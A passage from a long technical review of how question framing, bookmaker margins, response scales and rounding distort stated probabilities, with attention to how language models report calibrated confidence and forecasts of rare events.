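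If traders choose their stakes to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, and their beliefs are spread symmetrically, the market price equals their average belief. Later work showed that this result does not hold for other standard attitudes to risk in the same family. *Risk Aversion and Favourite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market* (2024) derives a favourite-longshot bias even though bettors are right on average and bookmakers compete. The bookmakers' margin drives away more favourite bettors than longshot bettors, which leaves bookmakers with a riskier mix of bets. If they dislike risk, they respond by offering worse odds on longshots.

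Prices can also differ from beliefs because bettors must wait to be paid. At 5% interest, a dollar guaranteed in a year is worth about 95 cents today. A contract that pays a dollar in a year on an event everyone considers certain may therefore trade at 95 cents, and the contract on the opposite outcome at 5 cents, although everyone knows it is worthless. Page and Clemen (2013) used this effect to explain a longshot bias in the prediction market InTrade, where longshots were overpriced long before closing but prices showed no significant bias near the end.

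A single model's report does not have this problem because it does not come from trading between people who disagree. But the problem returns when researchers judge a model's forecasts against market prices. A model that matches a 10-cent price on events that happen 3% of the time will look accurate, although it has only reproduced the market's error.

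## How the list of outcomes changes small probabilities

The probability that people give an event also depends on which alternatives the question lists. Psychologists call this partition dependence. When a question divides the possibilities into N outcomes, people's estimates shift toward 1/N. This raises any estimate below 1/N, so it can have a large effect on rare events.

### The pull toward equal shares

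Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, explain the effect through "ignorance priors", the equal chances people assign to possibilities they know nothing about. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities and a starting point of 1/2. Asking whether the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven and a starting point of 1/7, although the event is the same. People who know something relevant move away from the starting point, but often not far enough.

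A weighted mean describes the result:

report = (1 − w) × p + w × 1/N

Here p is the forecaster's judgment and w is the weight on equal shares. Suppose p is 2% and the question lists five outcomes, so an equal share is 20%. If w is 10%, the reported probability is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%, or 3.8%. It rises to 5.6% if w is 20%, and to about 10% if w is 44%. On a yes-or-no question, where an equal share is 50%, a weight of 15% raises a judgment of 3% to a reported probability of about 10%.

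A longer list adds less to each unlikely outcome but adds to more of them. Suppose an election has a favourite at 62% and 19 outsiders at 2% each, and w is 20%. If the question offers only "the favourite" and "anyone else", the outsiders together get 40.4%, close to their true 38%. If it lists all 20 candidates, each outsider gets 2.6%, and together they get 49.4%.

Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich published the original experiments on these wordings in 2003. In one, participants read part of a job candidate's recommendation letter and estimated the probability that the candidate would succeed. The median estimate was 40% with the two-way wording and 23% with the wording that suggested many candidates. Ding and Feldman repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans and mostly found the same effect, but weaker. They found no consistent support for it in the study where participants chose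 between two options instead of stating a probability.

### Prices for the same event under two lists

Markets provide stronger evidence that the list of outcomes can affect choices. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues, 2013) tested whether trading removes partition dependence. A Journalist's Resource summary with the same title gives the main numbers.

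In the laboratory, 192 people traded contracts on financial, sports and weather results. The researchers divided the range of each result into four intervals. One group traded a single contract covering the two lowest intervals, and another group traded a single contract covering the two highest, so each group had three contracts. For the temperature in Münster, Germany, separate contracts on 20–23.9°C and on 24°C or more traded at 0.354 and 0.496, a total of 0.85. The group with a single contract on 20°C or more priced it at 0.707.

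The two separate contracts together cost an average of 27 points more than the combined contract for financial results, 23 more for sports and 15 more for weather. Traders who knew nothing would price the combined contract at 1/3 and the two separate contracts at 2/3 in total, a gap of 33 points. If each group's prices added up to 1, the weighted-mean formula puts w at about 80% for finance, 69% for sports and 45% for weather. Weights this large suggest that the traders had little information.

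A second experiment ran for several weeks with 456 players. One question, according to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, was how many playoff games the Miami Heat basketball team would win. Some players had separate contracts for 4–7 and 8–11 wins, while others had one for 4–11. The players' own probability judgments added up to more when the intervals were separate, by a median of 20 points for basketball and 15 for World Cup football.

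Sonnemann and colleagues also looked for the effect in existing markets. In 153 markets on economic statistics, run by Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs, prices leaned toward equal probabilities. In records of 6.3 million horse starts, bettors overestimated longshots more when fewer horses ran, as a pull toward 1/N predicts. Either result could have other explanations, since nobody assigned the lists at random. The two experiments are more convincing because they compared different groupings of the same outcomes.

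These results make it harder to use choices to identify genuine miscalibration. An error that changes with the list is an elicitation artifact, even if people bet real money based on it. A model could state 10%, accept bets that make sense at 10%, and still be reacting to the list. To rule this out, the bets would have to divide the outcomes differently from the original question.

### Removing the bookmaker's margin

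The probabilities implied by a bookmaker's odds usually add up to more than 100%. The excess, called the overround, comes from the bookmaker's margin, and researchers have to remove it before they can treat the odds as forecasts. The probability they get for a longshot depends on the method they use to remove it.

The table shows three common corrections for an invented football match. The payouts include the stake, and the implied probabilities (1 divided by the payout) add up to 108%.

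| Outcome | Payout per 1 staked | Implied | Proportional | Power | Shin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 1.25 | 80% | 74.1% | 77.8% | 76.5% |
| Draw | 5.00 | 20% | 18.5% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| Away win | 12.50 | 8% | 7.4% | 5.8% | 6.0% |

The proportional correction divides every implied probability by 1.08. The power correction raises each one to the same exponent, here about 1.125, chosen so that the total is 100%. It reduces the longshot's probability by 27% of its value and the favourite's by 3%.

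The Shin correction, named after the economist Hyun Song Shin, assumes that a fraction z of the money comes from insiders who already know the result, and that the bookmaker sets odds to guard against them. If πᵢ is an implied probability and Π is the sum of all of them, the corrected probability is

pᵢ = [√(z² + 4(1 − z)πᵢ²/Π) − z] / [2(1 − z)]

with z chosen to make the total 100%. Here z is about 4.3%, and the longshot falls by 26%.

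Bookmakers tend to take more of their margin from longshots, so the proportional correction probably leaves the away win's probability too high. But the other two corrections also make assumptions about how bookmakers spread the margin, and only results from many matches can show which of the three fits best.

The choice between the power and proportional corrections barely affects the Brier score. If the power correction's probabilities were exactly right, using the proportional ones would add about 0.002 to the expected score, summed over the three outcomes. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, the combined forecast of seven models scored 0.507 over 104 matches, about 0.008 worse than the closing odds. A different correction probably wouldn't change that comparison much, though it could change the apparent error on longshots by a quarter.

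None of the corrections removes a pull toward 1/N. In the election example, the probabilities of all 20 candidates still add up to 100%, so there is no excess to remove.

### Model answers that exclude each other

When language models rate competing answers separately, the probabilities can add up to more than 100%, similar to a bookmaker's overround. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) describes a forecasting system that limits the total for mutually exclusive outcomes to 100%. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) instead uses the excess to correct the model's confidence in its own answer.

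Wang and Stengel-Eskin give the example of a model that hasn't learned when the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born. It may assign 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980, and also 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. They call this suggestibility, meaning that the model assigns a claim higher confidence because the claim appears in the prompt.

Their method has the model produce several alternatives to its answer, called distractors, and rate its confidence in each in a separate prompt. If the confidences in the original answer and the distractors add up to more than 100%, the method divides the confidence in the original answer by that total. With only the two birth years, each 60% would become 50%. A second model checks how the claims relate to one another and gives less weight to distractors that repeat each other or don't contradict the original answer.

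They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for suggestibility with 1,000 trivia questions. For many wrong answers, the model's total confidence across its own answer and the alternatives was near zero. But some totals were very high, and both the mean and the median were higher for wrong answers than for right ones. This supports the hypothesis that models accept contradictory claims more often when they have less knowledge of the subject.

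The next table shows the effect on ECE. The first four models answered questions from TriviaQA, and the last two answered harder ones from SimpleQA. Wang and Stengel-Eskin call the original measure "verbalized confidence", but in these tests it is the token probability of "Yes" relative to "No" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct. Their full method averages the normalized confidence with a sampled frequency.

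| Model | Original ECE | After normalization | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 | 0.171 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 | 0.084 | 0.177 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.189 | 0.168 | 0.044 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.300 | 0.218 | 0.121 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 | 0.164 | 0.089 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 | 0.105 | 0.088 |

Normalization alone removed between 11% and 78% of the ECE. This range does not measure how much of the error came from elicitation, because normalization also improved the AUROC of all six models. The distractors show which questions have several plausible answers, and this information could correct genuine overconfidence as well as suggestibility.

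The choice of distractors strongly affects calibration. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin counted every distractor equally, without checking for repeats, Qwen3-8B's ECE rose to 0.358, worse than with no correction. Like the proportional correction for odds, normalization reduces a 5% claim by the same ratio as an 80% claim. If a model inflates unlikely claims more than likely ones, the probabilities of the unlikely ones will still be too high afterwards.

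### Regrouping the options

*When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (Noh, Hong and Kang, 2026) is the closest direct test of partition dependence in models. It tests five "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of text, on multiple-choice questions about images. It then merges some of the options into one, such as "upper left or bottom right". Across 3,427 merged options, the smallest model's probability for the merged option was on average 11.5 points lower than the sum of its probabilities for the separate options. The gap in the largest model was 5.4 points.

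The direction of the effect matches partition dependence, but a pull toward 1/N cannot explain all of it. Such a pull can make the probability of "A or B" lower than the sum of the probabilities of A and B, but not lower than the probability of A alone. In the smallest model, 31% of merged options scored at least 5 points below their most likely part. When asked where a guitar was in relation to a dog, the model gave "upper left" 98% and "upper left or bottom right" only 31%. An average of the parts' scores predicted a merged option's score better than their sum did, as if the model were rating how well the whole phrase described the image.

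Training the smallest model on correct answers raised its accuracy from 60.8% to 66.6% but left the gap at 12.3 points. Training it on regrouped versions of the same questions cut the average discrepancy between groupings from 14.8 to 5.8 points without reducing accuracy. Improving the model's knowledge of the answers was therefore not enough to remove the grouping error.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested text models on 160 items, each with exactly three possible labels. They asked separately whether each label was correct and whether it was incorrect. They compared Jev, a commercial decision model, with two readouts from the general-purpose model Qwen3.8-27B.

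| Readout | Average total for the three labels | Average total for a statement and its negation |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| Qwen, token probability | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Qwen, stated probability | 1.03 | 1.05 |

All these totals should be 1. Qwen's token probabilities added up to well under 1, and in 196 of 480 pairs "no" was more probable than "yes" for both a statement and its negation. Its stated probabilities added up to slightly more than 1 on average. Since the model and the questions were the same, much of the inconsistency must come from the readout.

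Li and colleagues also compared two descriptions of the same event, "not X" and "either Y or Z". Based on research on human judgment, naming the alternatives should raise the probability, but it lowered it by 5 points for Jev and 6 points for Qwen's token probabilities. Models may therefore not share the human form of partition dependence. No published study seems to have tested how chat models' stated probabilities for the same future events change when only the number of listed outcomes varies.

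### Contradictions between forecasts

Related evidence comes from forecasts of real events. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* tested GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 questions from the benchmark ForecastBench. Another model wrote related questions, and the system forecast each one separately. Three rules should hold:

- The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1.
- The probabilities of a complete set of exclusive outcomes should add up to 1.
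- An event should be no more likely than a broader event that includes it. For example, winning by at least 5% should be no more likely than winning by at least 1%.

The mean squared error was 0.047 for negations and 0.224 for complete sets, which means the totals typically missed 100% by about 22 and 47 points, respectively (the square roots of the errors). For nested events, the probability of the more specific event exceeded that of the broader one by 1.9 points on average, counting correctly ordered pairs as zero.

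We can infer the direction of these errors from one of the paper's comparisons, which multiplied every forecast by the same constant. This changes the nested-event error in the same proportion, and that error fell by 4.9%, so the constant was about 0.95. The changes in the other two errors then imply that the probabilities of an event and its negation added up to about 103% on average, and those of complete sets of three or more outcomes to about 128%.

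A pull toward 50% on each yes-or-no question would produce this pattern. With two complementary questions, the pull raises one forecast as much as it lowers the other, so the total stays the same. With four exclusive outcomes, the total rises, and moving each forecast 28% of the way to 50% would bring it from 100% to 128%. But Platt scaling, which should reverse such a pull, made the contradictions worse, so a uniform pull is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

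Random variation between runs explains much of the negation error but little of the error for complete sets. Averaging ten runs reduced the squared negation error by 76% and the squared error for complete sets by 21%. If the runs were independent, averaging would remove 90% of the squared error due to noise, so noise would account for roughly 85% of the first error and 24% of the second.

Removing the contradictions did not reliably make the forecasts more accurate. The table compares several methods, and negative numbers indicate improvement. The trained model is a smaller language model that revises each forecast after reading the related forecasts and the reasoning behind them.

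| Method | Brier score | Errors in totals |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that removes every contradiction | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, asked to reconcile its forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained model, no penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −52% |
| Trained model, no access to reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |

Training without a penalty for contradictions made only a small, statistically insignificant difference to accuracy. Removing the reasoning eliminated most of the gain in accuracy but almost none of the gain in consistency. The improvement in the Brier score therefore came mainly from learning to use the reasoning, not from making the totals add up.

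### What a contradiction proves

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* uses an example to show that making forecasts consistent can make some of them less accurate. Suppose a system gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These cannot both be right, and the smallest adjustment that makes them consistent changes both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the second forecast improves, but the first, which was correct, becomes too high.

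A contradiction sets a minimum size for the error. Any consistent pair of probabilities must differ from 40% and 50% by at least 5 points in at least one of the two values. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) generalises this idea by treating stated probabilities as betting prices. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. The paper shows that the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest consistent set, where distance is the largest change to any single probability.

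They asked 15 models about 14 overlapping events in a stock's next-day return, such as whether it would fall within a certain range. The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, so on average at least one of Mistral's 14 probabilities was wrong by at least 20 percentage points. More consistent models also tended to have better Brier scores, but a forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still inaccurate, for example by giving 100% to a single very unlikely outcome.

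The size of an error does not reveal its cause. Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant details in the prompt could increase inconsistency tenfold, even though the events stayed the same. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) discusses two theories of human judgment in which the underlying probabilities are consistent, but people estimate them from a few noisy mental samples. In one theory, people also combine the samples with a prior. Someone who drew no samples and had a symmetric prior would report 50% for everything, so their probabilities for three mutually exclusive outcomes would add up to 150%. In the measurement model, b could be consistent while h and the noise produce the contradiction.

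Consistent reports are also ambiguous, because a model that sees all the alternatives in one prompt can use arithmetic to make its numbers add up. Wang and Stengel-Eskin use separate prompts for this reason.

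## Round numbers and the limits of the response scale

After a question fixes the outcomes, the model has to express its judgment as a number. In the measurement model, Q represents this step by rounding the judgment to one of the values the model uses. Rounding causes little error over most of the scale, but it can make a very small probability several times larger. Models also tend to give certain numbers, and may do so whatever their judgment. This habit can cause much larger errors than rounding.

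### How few numbers models use

Dai and Wang required the six models they tested to rate each answer with a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). The questions came from MMLU (1,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GSM8K (1,319 maths word problems) and TruthfulQA (817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions).

| Model | Commonest rating | Share of ratings | Share of top three ratings | Distinct ratings used | Accuracy at commonest rating |
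|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 | 85% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 | 83% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 | 71% |

Although 101 values were available, no model used more than 28, and three values covered at least 78.2% of each model's ratings. Dai and Wang ran the models at temperature 0, which makes them always pick the most probable next token. This can exaggerate clustering, but probably not by much. When they raised the temperature to 1, GPT-5.2 still chose a multiple of five for 88% of its ratings on MMLU, down from 94%.

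Other tasks produce similar clustering. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), two models rated their confidence in translations on a scale from 0 to 1. They could have written any decimal, but every rating was a multiple of 0.1.

### What rounding can explain

If a model's judgments are perfectly calibrated and it rounds each one to the nearest multiple of h, no report is off by more than h/2. A report that misses the true probability by e adds e² to the expected Brier score. When judgments are spread evenly, e is equally likely to be anywhere between −h/2 and h/2, so the average of e² is h²/12. Rounding to multiples of 5% (h = 0.05) therefore adds about 0.0002 to the expected Brier score, and rounding to multiples of 10% adds about 0.0008.

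Even this small loss doesn't appear as miscalibration. Reports of 15% would cover judgments from 12.5% to 17.5%, which average 15%, so the events would happen 15% of the time. The model loses a little resolution because it no longer distinguishes 13% from 17%. Rounding causes calibration error only when judgments bunch on one side of the reported value, for example if every report of 15% came from a judgment of 13%. That error cannot exceed h/2, so rounding to multiples of five can add at most 0.025 to ECE.

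Dai and Wang report errors much larger than rounding to multiples of five could produce. ECE ranges from 0.08 for GPT-5.2 to 0.17 for Qwen3-30B, and rounding could explain less than a third of the first figure and about a seventh of the second. They also report that 79% of the answers to which Gemini 3.1 Pro assigns 100 are right. If the model were rounding calibrated judgments to the nearest five, it would write 100 only for judgments of at least 97.5%, so at least 97.5% of those answers would be right.

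That figure needs checking, however, because it conflicts with the AUROC of 0.79 that the paper reports for Gemini. Gemini's overall accuracy was 78%, so 79% accuracy on answers rated 100 implies about 76% on the rest. With a difference that small, its AUROC could not exceed about 0.6, even if its lower ratings ranked the answers perfectly. To reach 0.79, Gemini must have been right on at least about 88% of the answers it rated 100. The figures for Qwen3-30B conflict in the same way.

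The paper's results for separate datasets also look too regular. For all six models, the gap between the most common rating and the accuracy of answers given that rating grows by exactly four points from MMLU to GSM8K and another four from GSM8K to TruthfulQA. Sampling error alone should shift each gap by a point or two.

Scoring mistakes may also have affected the results, since 78% is a surprisingly low score for GPT-5.2 on GSM8K. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) found that an automated scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because it often failed to recognise a correct answer inside a longer sentence. Such errors make a model look overconfident but don't affect how often it writes each number, so Dai and Wang's evidence of clustering is stronger than their evidence about the size of the calibration error.

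### Rounding and default values

A model that rounds still reports a number close to its judgment, whereas one that falls back on a default value may write 95 whether it judges an answer 70% or 99% likely to be correct. Dai and Wang think the most common ratings are defaults of this kind, and they suggest that models favour round numbers because such numbers appear often in training text. In the two open models they examined, multiples of five received over 92% of the probability among the most likely tokens for the rating. This confirms that the models prefer round numbers but doesn't show where the preference comes from.

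Low accuracy at a frequently used number rules out simple rounding of accurate estimates. It doesn't distinguish a default from genuine overconfidence, because a model whose internal estimate was 100% for every answer would also write 100 every time. A finer second measure can help. If it separates right from wrong answers among those rated 100, the model had information that the rating left out. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) uses one such measure, which averages over the number tokens the model might have written. But a measure could separate the answers while only distinguishing 99% from 99.9%, so this result would not prove that the model's underlying estimates were calibrated.

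### Changing the scale

Dai and Wang then changed the scale in three ways but kept the rest of the prompt and the endpoint descriptions the same.

The first experiment varied the number of steps on the response scale. The table shows the results, including an efficiency ratio averaged over the six models plus Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A higher ratio is supposed to mean that a model's ratings make better use of the information behind its answers.

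| Scale | Average efficiency ratio | ECE, GPT-5.2 | ECE, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0–10 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 0–20 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 0–50 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 0–100 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The 0–20 scale had the highest ratio for every model. In a second test, the bottom of the scale was raised to 20, 40 or 60 while the top stayed at 100. Models did not spread their ratings over the new range. On the 60–100 scale, the middle 90% of GPT-5.2's ratings covered only 7% of the range, compared with 12% on the 0–100 scale.

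Third, they used unusual ranges. On scales of 0–73, 14–86 and 7–79, between 69% and 83% of ratings were still multiples of five. On a scale of 3–38, between 9% and 21% of ratings fell clearly outside the permitted range. Models therefore seem to reuse familiar numbers instead of adjusting their ratings to the new scale.

The advantage of the 0–20 scale is less certain than the table suggests, because of how Dai and Wang compute the efficiency ratio. The ratio comes from signal detection theory, which studies how well an observer tells two kinds of things apart. Suppose someone has to decide whether sentences are positive or negative. Their sensitivity is

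d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences called positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences called positive. The function z, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. A hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% give a d′ of about 2.

Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence ratings. The efficiency ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′, and a ratio of 1 means the ratings reflect all the information used to make the decisions. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) estimated meta-d′ by fitting a statistical model to ratings at every confidence level. On tasks with two possible answers, they found ratios from about 0.65 to 0.90 for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508.

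Dai and Wang use a simpler calculation. They count a rating as high if it is more than 90% of the way up the scale, or 95% in a second version. They define meta-d′ as z(share of correct answers rated high) − z(share of wrong answers rated high), and their formula for d′ uses the same two shares. If both used the same cutoff, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ would always be 1, so the published ratios must depend on a second cutoff or method that the paper doesn't specify.

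Cacioli similarly objects to using this ratio for open-ended questions, where d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence and correctness. Cacioli abandoned the ratio in their own study for this reason. Psychologists designed the ratio for simple two-way choices, which none of Dai and Wang's three datasets offers.

Their meta-d′ still measures discrimination, and it was higher on the 0–20 scale than on the 0–100 scale for all seven models. But the gains were small. The largest, for Qwen3-30B, was from 1.22 to 1.34. If half of the wrong answers received high ratings on both scales, the share of correct answers with high ratings would have risen from 89% to 91%.

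A fixed cutoff also makes some comparisons between scales unfair. A rating of 95 is 95% of the way up the 0–100 scale but only 87.5% of the way up the 60–100 scale, so the same rating would pass the 90% cutoff on the first scale and fail it on the second. AUROC needs no cutoff and would allow a safer comparison, but the paper reports it only for the 0–100 scale.

The improvement in ECE also depends heavily on how the analyst groups the ratings. With ten equal-width bins, GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU fell from 0.082 on the 0–100 scale to 0.054 on the 0–20 scale. With ten equal-count bins, it fell only from 0.051 to 0.048. LLaMA-4-Maverick's ECE fell by 0.033 with equal-width bins but by only 0.003 with equal-count bins. Since these models use so few values, an analyst could avoid the problem by computing the gap between confidence and accuracy separately for each value.

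A coarser scale could still plausibly help. On MMLU, the entropy of GPT-5.2's ratings (a measure of how evenly they are spread) rose from 1.48 bits on the 0–100 scale to 2.85 bits on the 0–20 scale, equivalent to going from about three equally common values to about seven. With fewer familiar round numbers to choose from, the model distinguished more levels of confidence.

A coarser scale can be a disadvantage when the question has an exact numerical answer. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) found that coarser scales increased models' errors on problems that require Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Some error is unavoidable on such problems because the scale may not include the correct answer. If the answer is 8.33%, for example, the closest value on a 0–20 scale is 2, or 10%. Coarser scales also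 made models less likely to give an answer that matched a percentage in the prompt. Jhang notes that this need not mean the models were copying less, because a coarser scale also makes some matching answers harder to give.

### The lowest value a model will write

Dai and Wang studied confidence in answers, where most ratings are high. They did not test forecasts of rare events, for which the 0–20 scale would be a poor choice because its lowest value above zero stands for 5%.

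Suppose a model correctly estimates that an event has a 0.2% chance. The table shows how its expected scores change if it has to report a different probability. The logarithmic score penalises a forecast by −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

| Reported probability | Ratio to true probability | Added to Brier score | Added to logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.000004 | infinite |
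| 0.2% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.00006 | 0.007 bits |
| 5% | 25 | 0.0023 | 0.062 bits |

If an event has a 0.2% chance of happening and the lowest probability the model writes is 1%, the model overstates the chance fivefold. This raises the expected Brier score by only 3%, from 0.00200 to 0.00206, but raises the expected logarithmic score by a third, from 0.021 to 0.028 bits. Kalshi's one-cent minimum price has the same effect on its cheapest contracts. Rounding down to zero barely changes the expected Brier score, but the logarithmic penalty is infinite if the event occurs.

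Researchers often avoid infinite penalties by replacing zeros with a small number, which becomes the new lowest value. In one analysis in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation*, Jhang raises all answers below 0.5% to 0.5%, so a reported 0.2% would be multiplied by two and a half. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) discusses a related problem in estimating how often a model produces a rare output, where common measures of error are undefined for estimates of zero.

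The prompt can also set the lowest nonzero value a model can report. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) told models to choose from the multiples of five between 0 and 100, so they could report nothing between 0% and 5%. Models can use smaller numbers when the format allows them. In an example from Jhang's study, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the probability that a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club, and the prompt allowed decimals. The model answered 2% when asked for a single number, and 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5% when asked for five estimates.

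It is hard to test how models handle rare events because researchers seldom know the true probabilities. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, avoid this problem by asking about simulated worlds. In one experiment, they paused a city-building simulation, gave 24 models a description of the city, and asked about events such as disasters. They then ran the simulation 1,000 times from the same point to see how often each event happened.

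On 940 questions about events with a chance of 5% or less, the true probabilities averaged 1.5%. The models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, and every model scored worse than a constant forecast of 5%. A model that never wrote less than 5% could average 5%, but no plausible minimum would explain an average of 30%.

These results do not prove that the models were miscalibrated, because Lee and colleagues selected the questions by their true probability. Suppose a forecaster cannot tell which of many disasters are rare and gives each one a 10% chance. If 10% of the disasters happen, the forecaster is calibrated, but the forecasts will look too high on any subset chosen for being rare. Lee and colleagues also found that the size of the overestimate depended on details of how they asked the questions.

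### Why models avoid the middle of the scale

Some models also almost never answer in the middle of the scale. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, studied this with ProbCOPA, a set of 210 everyday situations, each paired with a possible effect. In one item, the situation is a drought and the possible effect is that crops perished. Between 25 and 30 people rated how likely each effect was on a slider from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, rated each item 30 times. People and models were given the same guide to the scale, in which 35–49 meant "somewhat unlikely", for example.

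People's ratings clustered at the bottom, middle and top of the scale, though many fell in between. The models mostly gave high or low ratings and rarely used the middle, although GPT-5 used it more often than the others. In a follow-up on 30 items, more reasoning did not significantly change any model's median rating for any item.

Rounding cannot explain this pattern, because 40, 50 and 60 are all round numbers. A tendency toward extreme answers is also the opposite of compression, so a correction that improves estimates on one task may worsen them on another. But ProbCOPA does not include true probabilities, and its human ratings are an uncertain guide to them. People disagreed most about the items with median ratings near the middle, and they did not closely agree on a middling probability for any item. The models' extreme ratings therefore differ from human ones but are not necessarily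 wrong.

The response format accounts for some of the extreme answers. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models how likely a statement was, requesting either a single probability or five estimates with a weight for each. Averaging the five estimates reduced the share of answers at the ends of the scale in all 15 model set-ups, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. Part of this reduction is arithmetic, since an average can be exactly 0% only if every estimate with any weight is 0%, and the same applies to 100%. Fewer extreme answers are not always an improvement, because in most set-ups the averages also moved less than the single answers when the model received new evidence.

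### Treating a rounded answer as an interval

People also round their answers when surveys ask them for probabilities. *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010) found strong evidence of rounding in the Health and Retirement Study, which asks older Americans for the percent chance of future events. The amount of rounding also depends on how the survey is conducted. In *Video in Survey Interviews*, people interviewed over live video were more likely to give rounded answers than people who filled in a web survey. Some methods make rounding unavoidable. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* describes an Indian survey in which people showed the chance of surviving to a certain age by putting up to ten beans on a plate, so the smallest chance above zero they could express was 10%.

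Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, found that people rounded in fairly stable ways across waves of the Health and Retirement Study. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle, and only about 5% did the reverse. People also chose 25 and 75 more often than other numbers ending in 5. An analyst who assumed a single rounding rule for everyone, or for the whole scale, would therefore misread many answers.

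Giustinelli and colleagues first use each person's answers to infer how that person rounds in each part of the scale and on each type of question. They then replace every answer with the range of beliefs it could represent. If someone only uses multiples of ten, an answer of 10% could mean anything from 5% to 15%. If someone also gives answers such as 1%, 2% and 4%, an answer of 3% probably means between 2.5% and 3.5%.

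The same method would work for a language model, and researchers can collect far more answers from a model than from a person. The method also limits how much of the gap rounding can explain when events reported at 10% happen 3% of the time. If the model uses multiples of five, a report of 10% covers judgments from 7.5% to 12.5%, so rounding can account for at most 2.5 of the 7 points. If it uses multiples of ten, rounding can account for up to 5 points. If it also never writes 0%, a report of 10% covers every judgment below 15%, so the whole gap could come from the scale.

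The intervals are valid only if the respondent is rounding. People sometimes answer "50%" to mean they don't know, and an interval from 45% to 55% would misrepresent that answer. A model that writes 95 by default creates the same problem. Researchers would need to identify default answers first, or give them much wider intervals.

### Odds and "1 in N"

A percentage scale has equal steps, which are very large relative to small probabilities. Answers in the form "1 in N" avoid this problem. Suppose a model uses only round values of N, such as 100, 200, 500 and 1,000, and picks the nearest one. At worst, it would report a chance of 1 in 350 as 1 in 200, which is 1.75 times too high. If the sequence continues with 2,000, 5,000 and so on, the error stays within this factor however rare the event is. A whole-number percentage scale with a minimum of 1% would overstate a chance of 1 in 10,000 by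 a factor of 100.

"1 in N" works badly for likely events because it has no values between 1 in 2 (50%) and 1 in 1 (100%). Odds can express any probability, since 499 to 1 against means 0.2% and 499 to 1 on means 99.8%. But either format, like bookmakers' odds grids, can still produce large errors if the available values are far apart. If a model favours "1 in 100" as much as it favours 95 on a percentage scale, changing the format only replaces one default answer with another.

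Most research on such formats concerns their use in questions rather than answers. Psychologists have found that people solve problems involving Bayes' rule better when the question gives natural frequencies, such as 100 people out of 10,000, instead of probabilities, such as 1%. Jhang's *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* tests both versions on language models, using counts out of 10,000 for the frequencies. Jhang points out that natural frequencies also reduce the number of calculation steps, so better answers could reflect easier arithmetic and wouldn't show that models report small probabilities more accurately in that form.

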